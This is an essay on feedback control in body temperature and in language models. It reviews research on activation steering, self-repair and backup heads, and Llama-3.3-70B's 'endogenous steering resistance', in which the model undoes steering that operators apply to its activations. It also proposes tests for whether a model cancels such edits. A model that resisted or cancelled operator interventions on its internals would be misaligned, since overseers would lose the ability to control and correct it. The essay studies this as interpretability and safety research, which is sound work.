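At least part of fever looks like the effect of a sensor that reads too cold, although textbooks describe fever as a rise in the set point. Both changes have the same effect on temperature, so one has to look inside the loop to tell which is happening. In *Effects of prostaglandin E2 on the electrical properties of thermally classified neurons*, Ranels and Griffin (2005) studied slices of the rat hypothalamus and found that prostaglandin E2, the chemical that acts in the brain to produce fever, inhibits the neurons that respond to warmth. Inhibiting them would weaken the signal telling the brain that the body is hot.

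*Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response* (Blomqvist, 2024) reviews evidence for a second site. Temperature signals from the body pass through a relay in the brainstem to the hypothalamus. In rats, prostaglandin at this relay dampens the "warm" signal and strengthens the "cold" one. Blocking its production there weakened fever. Blomqvist argues that this action doesn't cause fever by itself but stops the body from fighting a fever that has already begun. Conscious perception of temperature uses a different pathway, which prostaglandin at the relay seems to leave alone. If so, the brain contains something like the independent thermometer, but the part that regulates temperature doesn't use it. Blomqvist notes that nearly all of this work is in rodents.

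Researchers can also bias the sensor in people. In *Meperidine and skin surface warming additively reduce the shivering threshold*, Kimberger, Ali and colleagues (2007) cooled eight volunteers by running cold fluid into a vein, and recorded the core temperature at which each began to shiver. This threshold was 35.5 °C without warming or meperidine, and 34.9 °C when the researchers kept the skin warm. Skin temperature makes up about 20% of the signal that triggers these defences, so warm skin makes the body seem warmer than its core is. On that weighting, the difference in skin temperature between the two days should have lowered the threshold by about 0.3 °C. The measured drop was 0.6 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The opioid meperidine lowered the threshold to 34.2 °C, and the drug and warming together lowered it to 33.8 °C, with no sign that either changed the effect of the other.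 Two changes to r − b would add up in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show whether meperidine acts on r, on b or on something else.

The skin's contribution also complicates Lenhardt's experiment. Cold air removes heat from the body, which is a disturbance, but it also cools the skin, which makes the body seem colder than it is. Lenhardt and colleagues give this as a reason cooling may be counterproductive, since a lower skin temperature raises the body's target core temperature. The air thus acts at two entry points, with opposing effects.

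Some physiologists doubt that the body has a set point. Imeri describes their alternative, in which sweating, shivering and the other defences are separate loops, each with its own threshold. Body temperature settles where these loops balance, and fever shifts the thresholds. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* likewise calls the idea of a thermostat in the hypothalamus not particularly helpful. The predictions about cooling are the same either way, because a body with shifted thresholds also defends a higher temperature. But the dispute is relevant to anyone looking for the reference inside a language model, because a system can behave as if it had a target without storing that target anywhere as a single value.

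### Entry points in a language model

The same four entry points have plausible counterparts in a language model. This is still an analogy, because researchers have not identified a complete loop of this kind in any model.

| Entry point | Heated room | Body | Candidate in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Turning the dial | Raised target in fever | Instructions, or dispositions from training |
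| Sensor | Ice pack on the thermostat | Warmed skin | The model's reading of its own output |
| Regulated quantity | Fan heater | Hot weather, exercise | A vector added to the activations |
| The loop itself | Unplugging the thermostat | Sedation | Ablating whatever does the correcting |

Instructions are the most natural candidate for the reference. If a user asks how to organise a closet, the question stays in the context while the model writes, so later computation can compare the answer with it. McKenzie and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens the model generated, which left the activations at the question unchanged. If an operator steered at every token, including those of the question, the vector might also change the model's representation of the question, and so move the reference along with the answer. Dispositions from training, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests,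 could serve as references that no prompt states. A reference could also be the output of a higher loop, as in perceptual control theory.

However, an instruction does not have to change the target. McKenzie and colleagues told models to stop and force themselves back on track if they noticed they were going off-topic, and the models then restarted their answers more often. The question was the same as before, so the target presumably was too. The instruction may have made the correction stronger or more likely, which corresponds to changing k in the toy system. McKenzie and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the instruction just makes phrases like "wait, that's wrong" more likely.

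The best evidence for the sensor comes from a control experiment in the same work, in which McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic text that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and gave it to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The model corrected itself and began again in 7 to 13.5% of cases, so the text alone can trigger a correction without the model detecting the vector in its activations. It restarted less often when the steering was on. One possible reason is that the vector also affects how the model reads its text, as in the toy case where a push also biases the sensor. For example, a vector for cookery might make a digression about recipes look relevant. But steering could also reduce restarts by making the model worse at writing anything else.

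### Is an added vector a disturbance?

The effect of the edit h′ = h + αv on a feedback loop depends on how the model uses the direction v. If v lies along the regulated quantity, the vector is a disturbance. If later layers read the target from v, the edit changes the target, and if they read the model's progress from v, it biases that measurement. All three can look like disturbances because the operator adds the vector from outside, at a fixed strength.

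Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering without any loop. In their account, a model assigns a probability to a concept, such as a persona it might adopt, and combines two terms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Steering changes the prior odds, and examples in the prompt change the likelihood ratio. Suppose the log odds of a persona start at −4, a probability of about 2%. Examples that add 3 bring the log odds to −1, or 27%. A steering vector that adds 2 then brings them to +1, or 73%. The combination can look like a sudden change of character, although each part adds only a fixed amount to the log odds.

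Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, and asked the model yes-or-no questions after up to 128 examples while steering it at various strengths. At steering strengths left out when fitting the equation, their predictions correlated with the model's actual answer probabilities at 0.98 on average.

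Nothing in this equation opposes the vector. A shift of +2 stays +2 however many examples follow, though enough examples of the opposite behaviour can outweigh it. The equation also allows a model to recover from steering without an error signal. Once the model had written some text on the right topic, that text would count as evidence for the original task and make more on-topic text likely. The close fit is therefore a reason to take the simpler account seriously, but it does not rule out a controller, because Bigelow and colleagues measured short answers to single questions, and a slow feedback loop would be detectable only over a long text.

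Other experiments show that one vector can have several effects, and that different vectors can have the same visible effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness also changed the model's estimated belief in anger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes two vectors, one for how harmful a request is and one for refusing, and adding either to the activations on a harmless request makes a model refuse. To separate them, the experimenters appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed the model's answer to a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while with the refusal vector the answer mostly remained "No".

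The harmfulness vector appears to change the model's assessment of the request, much as a sensor bias would, while the refusal vector appears to act further along, on the reply. The result for harmfulness is convincing because "Certainly" is the opposite of what a general push towards refusing would produce. The result for refusal is weaker because "No" is a typical word of refusal, so the vector might have produced it directly, whatever the model's assessment was. Neither result shows that a loop exists, but the test is a good example of how to find out where an edit acts, because it uses a second question to which the two explanations predict different answers.

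### Testing whether an edit has moved the target

In the toy system, redefining the reference has a lasting effect, but so does a push when there is no working loop, and y ends at +1 in both cases. A lasting effect is therefore not enough to conclude that a vector has redefined a model's reference.

A second, smaller push can distinguish a shifted reference from the absence of a loop. If the experimenter applies −0.5 after y has settled at +1, y drops to 0.5 in both cases, but it climbs back through 0.75 and 0.875 to 1 only if there is a loop with a shifted reference. A model whose reference had moved should return to its new behaviour after a small push, as a feverish body returns to its raised temperature after being cooled. To test a vector that makes a model more honest, the experimenter would add a weak vector towards dishonesty and check whether honesty recovered while both vectors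 were still on. A recovery would not show whether the first vector had moved the reference or biased the sensor.

Removing the original edit is another test. If the loop had cancelled the edit as a disturbance, y jumps to −1. If the edit had shifted the loop's reference, y starts at 1 and gradually returns to 0. If there is no loop, y falls to 0 immediately.

Edits that act at several points make these patterns harder to interpret. Suppose a vector of strength 1 pushes y by 1 and also moves the reference by 0.5. Then y starts at 1 and settles at 0.5, just as it would under a proportional controller with a gain of 1, which removes half of the push. Adding a counter-push of −0.5 still distinguishes the two cases, because the loop with the shifted reference returns y to 0.5, while the proportional controller lets it settle at 0.25.

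*Hypothermia evoked by stimulation of medial preoptic nucleus protects the brain* reports such a comparison in mice. The experimenters cooled some mice by activating neurons in a part of the brain that regulates temperature, and cooled others from the surface. The surface-cooled mice shivered uncontrollably, and their stress hormones and blood sugar rose. The stimulated mice became cold without shivering, so their bodies were not resisting the cooling. The stimulation could have either changed their target temperature or switched off their defences. To tell which, one would have to cool the stimulated mice further, or warm them, and see whether they defended their new temperature.

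Language models present a difficulty that mice do not, because a model takes its own earlier text as input. Text produced under an edit remains after the edit is removed, and it can lead the model to continue in the same vein even if the edit never changed a reference. To allow for this, an experimenter can give the same text to an unsteered copy of the model, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they studied restarts, and count only the difference between the two models as evidence about the loop.

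## Where a language model could hold a feedback loop

A feedback loop needs a return path through which a correction changes what the controller measures next. Within a single pass, a transformer has no such path back to an edited layer. Across tokens it has two, one through the text it has written and one through the activations it keeps in memory.

### Compensation within a single pass

If an operator adds a vector at layer 30 of an 80-layer model, the later layers can produce outputs that counteract it. This is feedforward compensation, because those outputs don't reach layer 30 during the same forward pass.

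Successive layers could still behave like a short feedback loop, although each layer would need its own weights and the chain would start afresh at the next token. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. On that view, layer 32 reads the stream after layer 31 has corrected it, and could remove part of what is left of a push. If three layers each removed half of what remained, an eighth of the push would be left. Skifstad and colleagues add an external controller that measures the activation at each layer and corrects it in proportion to its distance from a target, but they do not look for such a chain within the model itself.

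### Self-repair

Most of the evidence for compensation within a forward pass comes from experiments that damage a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

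In the paper's examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the damage. Some of the MLP layers (the small networks that work on each token separately) normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. A proportional controller with a gain of 2.3 would remove the same share of a push. The result was surprising because the developers had trained this model without dropout. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that have backups.

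In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the score.

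Some of this repair happens without the model detecting an error. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, it normalises the stream, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream ends up larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the change in normalisation enlarges everything by 2%. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.5, and the enlargement raises it to 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In one model, even the removal of last-layer heads seemed to be repaired, although there was no later head or MLP to do it.

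Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to what they call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a score and a later one, in response, always subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The later component has only stopped its usual subtraction, though it can look like a backup. They warn that more of self-repair may likewise be a by-product of other mechanisms.

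### Backups for a particular loss

More recently, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what activates backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must supply "Mary". Much of its preference for "Mary" comes from three attention heads, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

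Their method measures the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads present and then without them, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case. They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if every known backup ranks above every other head and about 0.5 for a random ranking. Their method had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

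A controller that regulated Mary's lead would respond to anything that reduced it. To test whether the backups respond to damage in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in the damage caused by removing them, the size of the resulting change in the model's output, and their depth in the network. When these sets were removed, the ranking's AUC for identifying the known backups was only 0.40 ± 0.13. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to the amount of damage. This makes them look more like spare parts than a controller of the output, although other kinds of damage might recruit other backups that this score does not count.

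The backup heads carry the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups also responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation was not the cause. The pattern is weaker on other tasks. Heads with higher growth scores tended to carry more of the repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

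### Layers that reverse the layer before

Removing a component differs from adding a vector, so self-repair is only indirect evidence about steering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because it examines how layers react to additions to the stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent in untrained models and developed during pretraining.

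Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size to check that the later layer was reacting to it. The later layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that contribution. They also calculated the later layer's response to small pushes in different directions. Among the directions the earlier layer wrote to most strongly, the response was about −1 in some, which cancels a small push completely, and about +0.5 in others, which amplifies it. Whether the next layer cancels or strengthens a steering vector may therefore depend on the vector's direction.

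This correction began to weaken once the experimenters amplified the earlier contribution beyond about two to three times its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very strong vectors because it has to exceed the model's capacity to correct it. They did not test this on steering vectors, however, and steering would also need strong vectors if the model were merely insensitive to weak ones. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, although a chain of layers that kept checking for a remainder would presumably produce some opposition further up.

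In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) effectively ran a removal test within a single pass. They added a steering vector at one layer of a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted it at a later layer, keeping everything the layers in between had written. If those layers had written an opposing vector, it would have remained after the subtraction and pushed the answer in the direction opposite to the steering.

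In all 14 cases, the subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless it was applied late in the network, from about layer 22 onward in Qwen and layer 18 onward in Llama. Shih and colleagues report no reversal, but they were not looking for one. The vectors seem to have passed through the stream without much counteraction until late layers used them. This is evidence against strong cancellation in these cases, but the vectors were for simple language tasks, such as translating into Spanish, not for safety.

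### Two return paths across tokens

The first return path is the generated text. Each new token enters at the bottom of the network on the next pass, so every layer can respond to it, including the layers below the edit. If the regulated quantity is something like relevance to the question, the model can measure it from the text of its answer and correct it by writing something different.

The second path is the key–value cache. At every layer, the model stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When a later token is processed, an attention head compares that token with the stored keys to set a weight for each earlier token, and then takes the weighted average of the stored values:

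output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)/(a₁ + a₂ + …)

where each v is a stored value and each a its weight. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs (2025)*, a single edit to the cache after the model has read the prompt influences the tokens that follow. If the cache can carry a push forward, it could also carry a correction.

The cache can hold information that contradicts the text. Shih and colleagues trained models to write out the changing state of a puzzle step by step. They then altered the state in the activations at one token without changing the written token. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed the next state from the altered value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. The correct value was still in the text, but the model usually did not use it to restore the original state.

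The two paths have opposite weaknesses. A loop through the text can run once per token, but each pass carries little information. Llama 3's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. An internal deviation that does not change the chosen token leaves no trace in the text.

The cache holds thousands of numbers per token, but it carries information only to higher layers. At later tokens, only layers above 40 can read what layer 40 wrote. Each correction that responds to the result of the previous one must therefore happen at least one layer higher. If the operator steers at layer 30 of 80, the cache alone allows at most about 50 rounds of correcting and checking, so a loop that runs for hundreds of tokens has to pass through the text. Training would also have to build the necessary circuit separately into each layer that makes a correction.

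### Can this memory accumulate error?

Integral action requires a sum of past errors, whereas an attention head computes an average. The difference is important. Suppose a model could measure its error at every earlier token and corrected by K times the average:

y(t) = 1 − K × (average of all earlier values of y)

With K = 1, y goes 1, 0, 0.5 and then stays at 0.5. With K = 4, it first swings to −3 and 5 but settles at 0.2. Proportional action leaves the same remainder, 1/(1 + K), so averaging all past errors is not enough to remove a constant push. The model would have to multiply the average by the number of tokens to recover the sum. Transformers have information about position, so the architecture does not rule this out, but nobody has identified a circuit that does it.

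A model also doesn't rewrite its cache. It can only add entries, so it can weaken an old correction only by adding opposing ones or by attending to it less. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a correction stored over 100 tokens loses half its weight after another 100. The stored correction would fade, so the feedback loop would leave part of the intervention uncancelled.

A model could also use the cache to cancel a vector without feedback. The operator adds the same vector at every token, so if a head averaged the stream over many tokens, the changing content would largely average out and the vector would remain. A later layer could then write the vector's opposite. This mechanism would even produce an after-effect, because the average would still include steered tokens when the steering stopped. But it would not measure the result of its correction, so if an experimenter weakened the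 correction, it could not compensate as an integrator would.

Occasional restarts, such as those McKenzie and colleagues observed, need a much simpler memory than an integrator does. A phrase like "wait" stays in the context and can influence the rest of the answer, but it records one event rather than a running total. If the steering continues, a model that can only restart should drift again at about the same rate, while a model with an integrator should drift less and less. McKenzie and colleagues found that the latents associated with self-correction stayed at 2.1 times their baseline after a recovery, which suggests that some of the disturbance persisted.

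### Telling feedback from other explanations

Steering can have less effect than expected for several reasons. Four measurements help tell them apart: how much of a constant push remains, how that amount changes over tokens, how it depends on the size of the push, and what happens when the push stops.

| Explanation | Remainder | Change over tokens | Stronger pushes | After the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
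| Integral feedback | None, if the correction is below its limit | Shrinks towards zero | Any excess over the limit gets through in full | Opposite deviation, which fades |
| Proportional compensation in later layers | A fixed share | Present from the first steered token | Grows in proportion | No deviation |
| Redundancy | Small where a spare part exists | Present from the first steered token | Grows sharply once the push disrupts the spare too | No deviation |
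| Text conditioning | Depends on the text so far | Follows the text | Can change suddenly | Continues in the direction of the text |

A decline over tokens could come from feedback or from text conditioning alone (a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written). To tell which, the experimenter has to compare versions of the model on identical text.

A remainder at a single strength is ambiguous too, because an integral loop that has reached saturation can leave as much of the push as a proportional one. The two differ at other strengths:

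| Push | Left by an integral loop with its correction limited to 0.6 | Left by a proportional loop with a gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

In a real model, normalisation also makes the effect of an added vector level off as the vector gets longer, even if nothing opposes it. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the operator adds a vector at right angles to it. After normalisation rescales the sum to length one, its component along the added vector is 0.71 if that vector has length 10, 0.89 at length 20 and 0.97 at length 40.

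Choosing the vectors' strength is also difficult. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural size, the effect fell below 2% of what they achieved by copying in the correct activations at all later layers. If a model learned in training to correct natural errors, a vector strong enough to change behaviour may overwhelm that correction, while a weaker one may have no visible effect even without it. Experimenters may therefore have to look for the correction in the activations rather than in the text.

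### The removal test

Nobody appears to have published the most informative of these experiments, which is to steer a model long enough for it to build up a correction, then stop steering and check whether the model overshoots in the opposite direction.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) report the nearest result in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They steered models for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes for only one token, and then let them continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, the models often kept much of the intended behaviour. The steering could even affect the format of a final answer given after a stretch of reasoning.

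This persistence has the opposite sign from an after-effect, but it is weak evidence against an integrator. A loop that corrects 1% of the error at each token would have stored almost no correction after one token. The early steering also influenced the text, which alone could have sustained the behaviour.

A proper test would steer a model for several hundred tokens and then switch the steering off. A second, unsteered copy would read the same text and build its own cache. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two in the next tokens would come from the cache. If the model uses integral feedback, the first copy should lean away from the steered behaviour compared with the second, and more strongly after longer steering. Reversing the steering vector should reverse the effect.

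A null result in this test would not rule out a stored correction. The first model's cache contains traces of the steering vector as well as any correction, and the two point in opposite directions, so the experimenter would see no difference if they were equally strong. A clear reversal would be much stronger evidence of a correction, since neither redundancy nor the text could produce it. The experimenter would still have to weaken the correction and see whether the model compensated, because a model that averages the vector over its cache and subtracts it would also produce a reversal.

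## Recovery from off-topic steering in Llama 3.3 70B

The best-known evidence that a language model can counteract steering comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes restarted an off-topic answer while the steering vector was still on. This behavior is called endogenous steering resistance (ESR). The July 2026 version of their paper includes two controls that help show where the correction comes from.

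### How the experiment worked

McKenzie and colleagues asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or add two fractions. In each trial they steered the model with an SAE latent unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked how to calculate probability while steering with a latent for lists of human body positions. Llama began by telling the user to stand with both feet together, lean forward and count the "zaps" in their body. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability properly. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second scored 75.

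The experiment excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's unsteered answer to the same question, so that the steering would be off-topic. It also excluded latents whose labels were below the median for concreteness, because models rarely recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Labels about the assistant's manner, such as declining a request diplomatically, generally counted as abstract. The experiment therefore favoured vectors that models were more likely to resist, and vectors for honesty or refusal look more like the ones it excluded.

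The choice of layer also made resistance more likely to appear. The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33, where they had found clearer examples of ESR. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct it. For Gemma-2-27B, they likewise chose whichever of two layers produced more ESR.

They set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. This makes the steering derail each model about equally, but it would also hide any constant compensation. If the later layers of one model always removed half of the vector, the calibration would settle on about twice the strength, and the first attempt would still score 30. ESR therefore measures what happens after a vector has overcome any resistance that doesn't show in the output.

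A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts, but only where the text explicitly started over. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. This gives two rates:

multi-attempt rate = responses with an explicit restart / all responses

ESR rate = responses with a restart that improved the score / all responses

An answer that drifts back to the question without comment counts towards neither. McKenzie and colleagues tried to capture such cases with a second judge, and a person also rated 40 of the responses. The person gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to those the judge had rated 8 or higher for recovery, partly because some of them had never gone off-topic. The researchers based no quantitative claim on this judge, so nobody knows how common silent recovery is.

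### How often the model recovered

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses, and its score improved in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts helped. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.1% of responses and had ESR rates below 1%.

Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials, and the average score was 90.9. The steered 70B model's first attempts averaged 26.3. This is good evidence that the steering caused the restarts. The result doesn't depend much on the judge. When four other models regraded 1,000 responses, the judges agreed 90 to 96% of the time on whether a response contained a restart, and all of them ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

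ESR peaked at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and very strong steering makes the text incoherent. Strong steering would defeat both a controller with a limit on its correction and any process that needs the model to write coherently, so the peak does not favour either explanation.

McKenzie and colleagues also checked whether the effect was specific to SAE directions. They computed steering vectors from the model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles and used 62 of them to produce 278 responses. The ESR rate was 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.5%), close to the original rate. Both kinds of vector represent concrete topics, so the result is weak evidence about vectors for behaviour.

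### The text alone can trigger a restart

The model could have detected either the vector in its activations or the strange text the vector had produced. To tell which, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginnings of off-topic answers written under steering and had it continue them. They compared these continuations with steered runs on the same questions.

| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
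|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, nothing supplied | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

About 7 to 13% of responses recovered without steering, and about 1 to 1.5% with it (the product of the last two columns). The steered rate is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early. The comparison is approximate because McKenzie and colleagues did not keep separate steered counts for each length, but the gap is large.

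The text must trigger the restarts that occur without steering, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest in a summary for lay readers that it often triggers those under steering too. In control terms, the sensor relies at least partly on the generated text being fed back into the model.

This sensor is unreliable even without interference. In at least 86% of cases, the unsteered model did not openly restart, although its answer had begun with several sentences on the wrong subject. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar weakness in 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The difference is the blind spot:

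blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 75%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. On three sets of math problems, the blind spot was between 32% and 69% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 83% and 97% for Llama-3.1-8B. This could explain part of the difference in ESR between the two models, since the larger one more often corrects errors in its own text even without steering. However, wrong sums and digressions are different kinds of error, so this explanation is only plausible.

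The models in Tsui's experiments were often able to correct an error but did not start doing so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, in which such words are rare. Tsui also computed the average difference in activations between errors in the model's answer and the same errors in the user's message. Subtracting this difference at one layer made Llama-3.1-8B correct more of its own errors. Steering can therefore strengthen or weaken self-correction, depending on the direction.

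The prefix lengths also provide a rough test for integral action. If the model added up its error as it read, it should restart more often after more off-topic text. The restart rate rose between 500 and 1,100 characters but not after that. This is only weak evidence against integral action, because the longest passages came from answers in which the model had gone furthest without correcting itself, and those questions or vectors may have been harder.

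### Staying on topic after a restart

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether relevant text in the context is enough to keep the model on topic after a restart. They took 447 episodes of ESR and compared the average scores of three kinds of steered continuation:

| Continuation under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No supplied text | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
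| After the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about 22 of the 46 points between the lowest and highest scores. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text does not fully explain the model's resistance after a restart. The remaining 24 points could come from a correction that the model stores and keeps applying.

At least some of this remainder has simpler explanations. The 54.5 is an average over 447 successful recoveries, so those answers were already known to have improved, whereas the continuations after a supplied passage were included whether or not they improved. After an actual restart, the context also contains the model's statement that its earlier answer was a mistake, and often an apology. These words could make another digression less likely even without any stored error. Adding the same words to the supplied passages, and comparing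 all continuations regardless of success, would show how much of the remainder is still unexplained.

### Latents linked to restarting

McKenzie and colleagues looked for parts of the network involved in restarts by comparing the model's activations on matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. They selected 26 SAE latents that seemed to distinguish the two and ablated them during steering. As a control, they ablated three random sets of 26 latents that were about as active.

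| Condition | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate | Average score of first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| Steering, 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| Steering, 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

Ablating the selected latents cut restarts by about 25%, while ablating random ones did not reduce them. The quality of the first attempt hardly changed, so the reduction was probably not due to general damage to the model. But about three quarters of the restarts remained, so the 26 latents are at most part of the mechanism.

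It is also unclear what these latents represent. Only 14 of them were significantly more active on off-topic answers, and eight were, if anything, more active on relevant ones. Some of their labels suggest hesitation or mistakes, while others refer to document formatting or acknowledgements sections in academic writing.

McKenzie and colleagues also ran a test on 20 new questions, because they had found the latents with the same 38 questions on which they measured ESR. The ESR rate was 5.0% without ablation. It fell to 3.3% when they ablated only the 18 latents that leaned towards off-topic text, to 2.9% when they ablated only the eight that leaned the other way, and to 3.8% when they ablated all 26. Each condition had about 240 responses, so recoveries fell from 12 to 8, 7 and 9, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The drop in restarts is clearer, from 23 to between 11 and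 14. But if the latents simply detected off-topic text, ablating the eight that leaned the other way should not have reduced restarts.

The first version of the paper presented the ablation as evidence for dedicated circuits that check the model's consistency. AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* describes the finding the same way. In the later version of the paper, McKenzie and colleagues drop this claim. They say that the latents are causally involved in explicit restarts but may not form a clean circuit for detecting off-topic text.

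They also followed the latents through 146 successful recoveries. During the off-topic passage, the latents were 4.4 times as active as in answers that never went wrong. This activity began to fall before the model wrote anything like "wait", while latents associated with backtracking rose and peaked shortly afterwards. This order is consistent with detection leading to correction. But the comparison doesn't show whether the latents predict a restart. That would require comparing these recoveries with the much more common episodes in which the model went off-topic and did not restart.

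### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its multi-attempt rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of prompt raised the ESR rate from 0.4% to 2.2%.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six wordings of the prompt. In one, they told the model that an SAE latent was steering it, named the latent and said to ignore it. All six improved the 70B model's results, but the instruction to watch for digressions worked best. One would expect this from error feedback, which does not depend on the cause of a deviation. The comparison is biased, though, because the metric counts explicit restarts and the best-performing prompt includes an instruction to make them. A model that ignored the named latent from the first word would have nothing to restart, so the metric would not count its success.

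For the fine-tuning experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote two kinds of training example based on the 38 questions. Some were ordinary good answers, while others began on an unrelated subject, such as Roman aqueducts, then acknowledged the mistake and answered the question. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on various mixtures of the two. They excluded the digressions from the training objective so that the model would learn to recover from them without learning to produce them. They then recalibrated the steering strength for each trained model.

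Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's ESR rate to 18.3%, but the paper reports that the model only restarted more often, and each restart was no more likely to succeed. The ESR rate is the restart rate multiplied by the share of restarts that help, so more frequent restarts can raise it on their own. For example, if half of restarts help, a model that restarts in 36% of its answers has an ESR rate of 18%. McKenzie and colleagues write in one passage on their project page that the fine-tuned model also learned how to succeed, which conflicts with the paper and with another passage on the same page.

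One of the paper's explanations is that steering limits how often corrections succeed, regardless of how the model was trained. The test with supplied text supports this, at least for the 70B model, since about 95% of its restarts succeeded without steering and about 50% with it.

### How this differs from an ideal controller

An integral controller would respond to the vector in every answer, and its correction would grow until the vector had no effect. Llama-3.3-70B openly responded to it in about one answer in 14, and about half of those responses failed.

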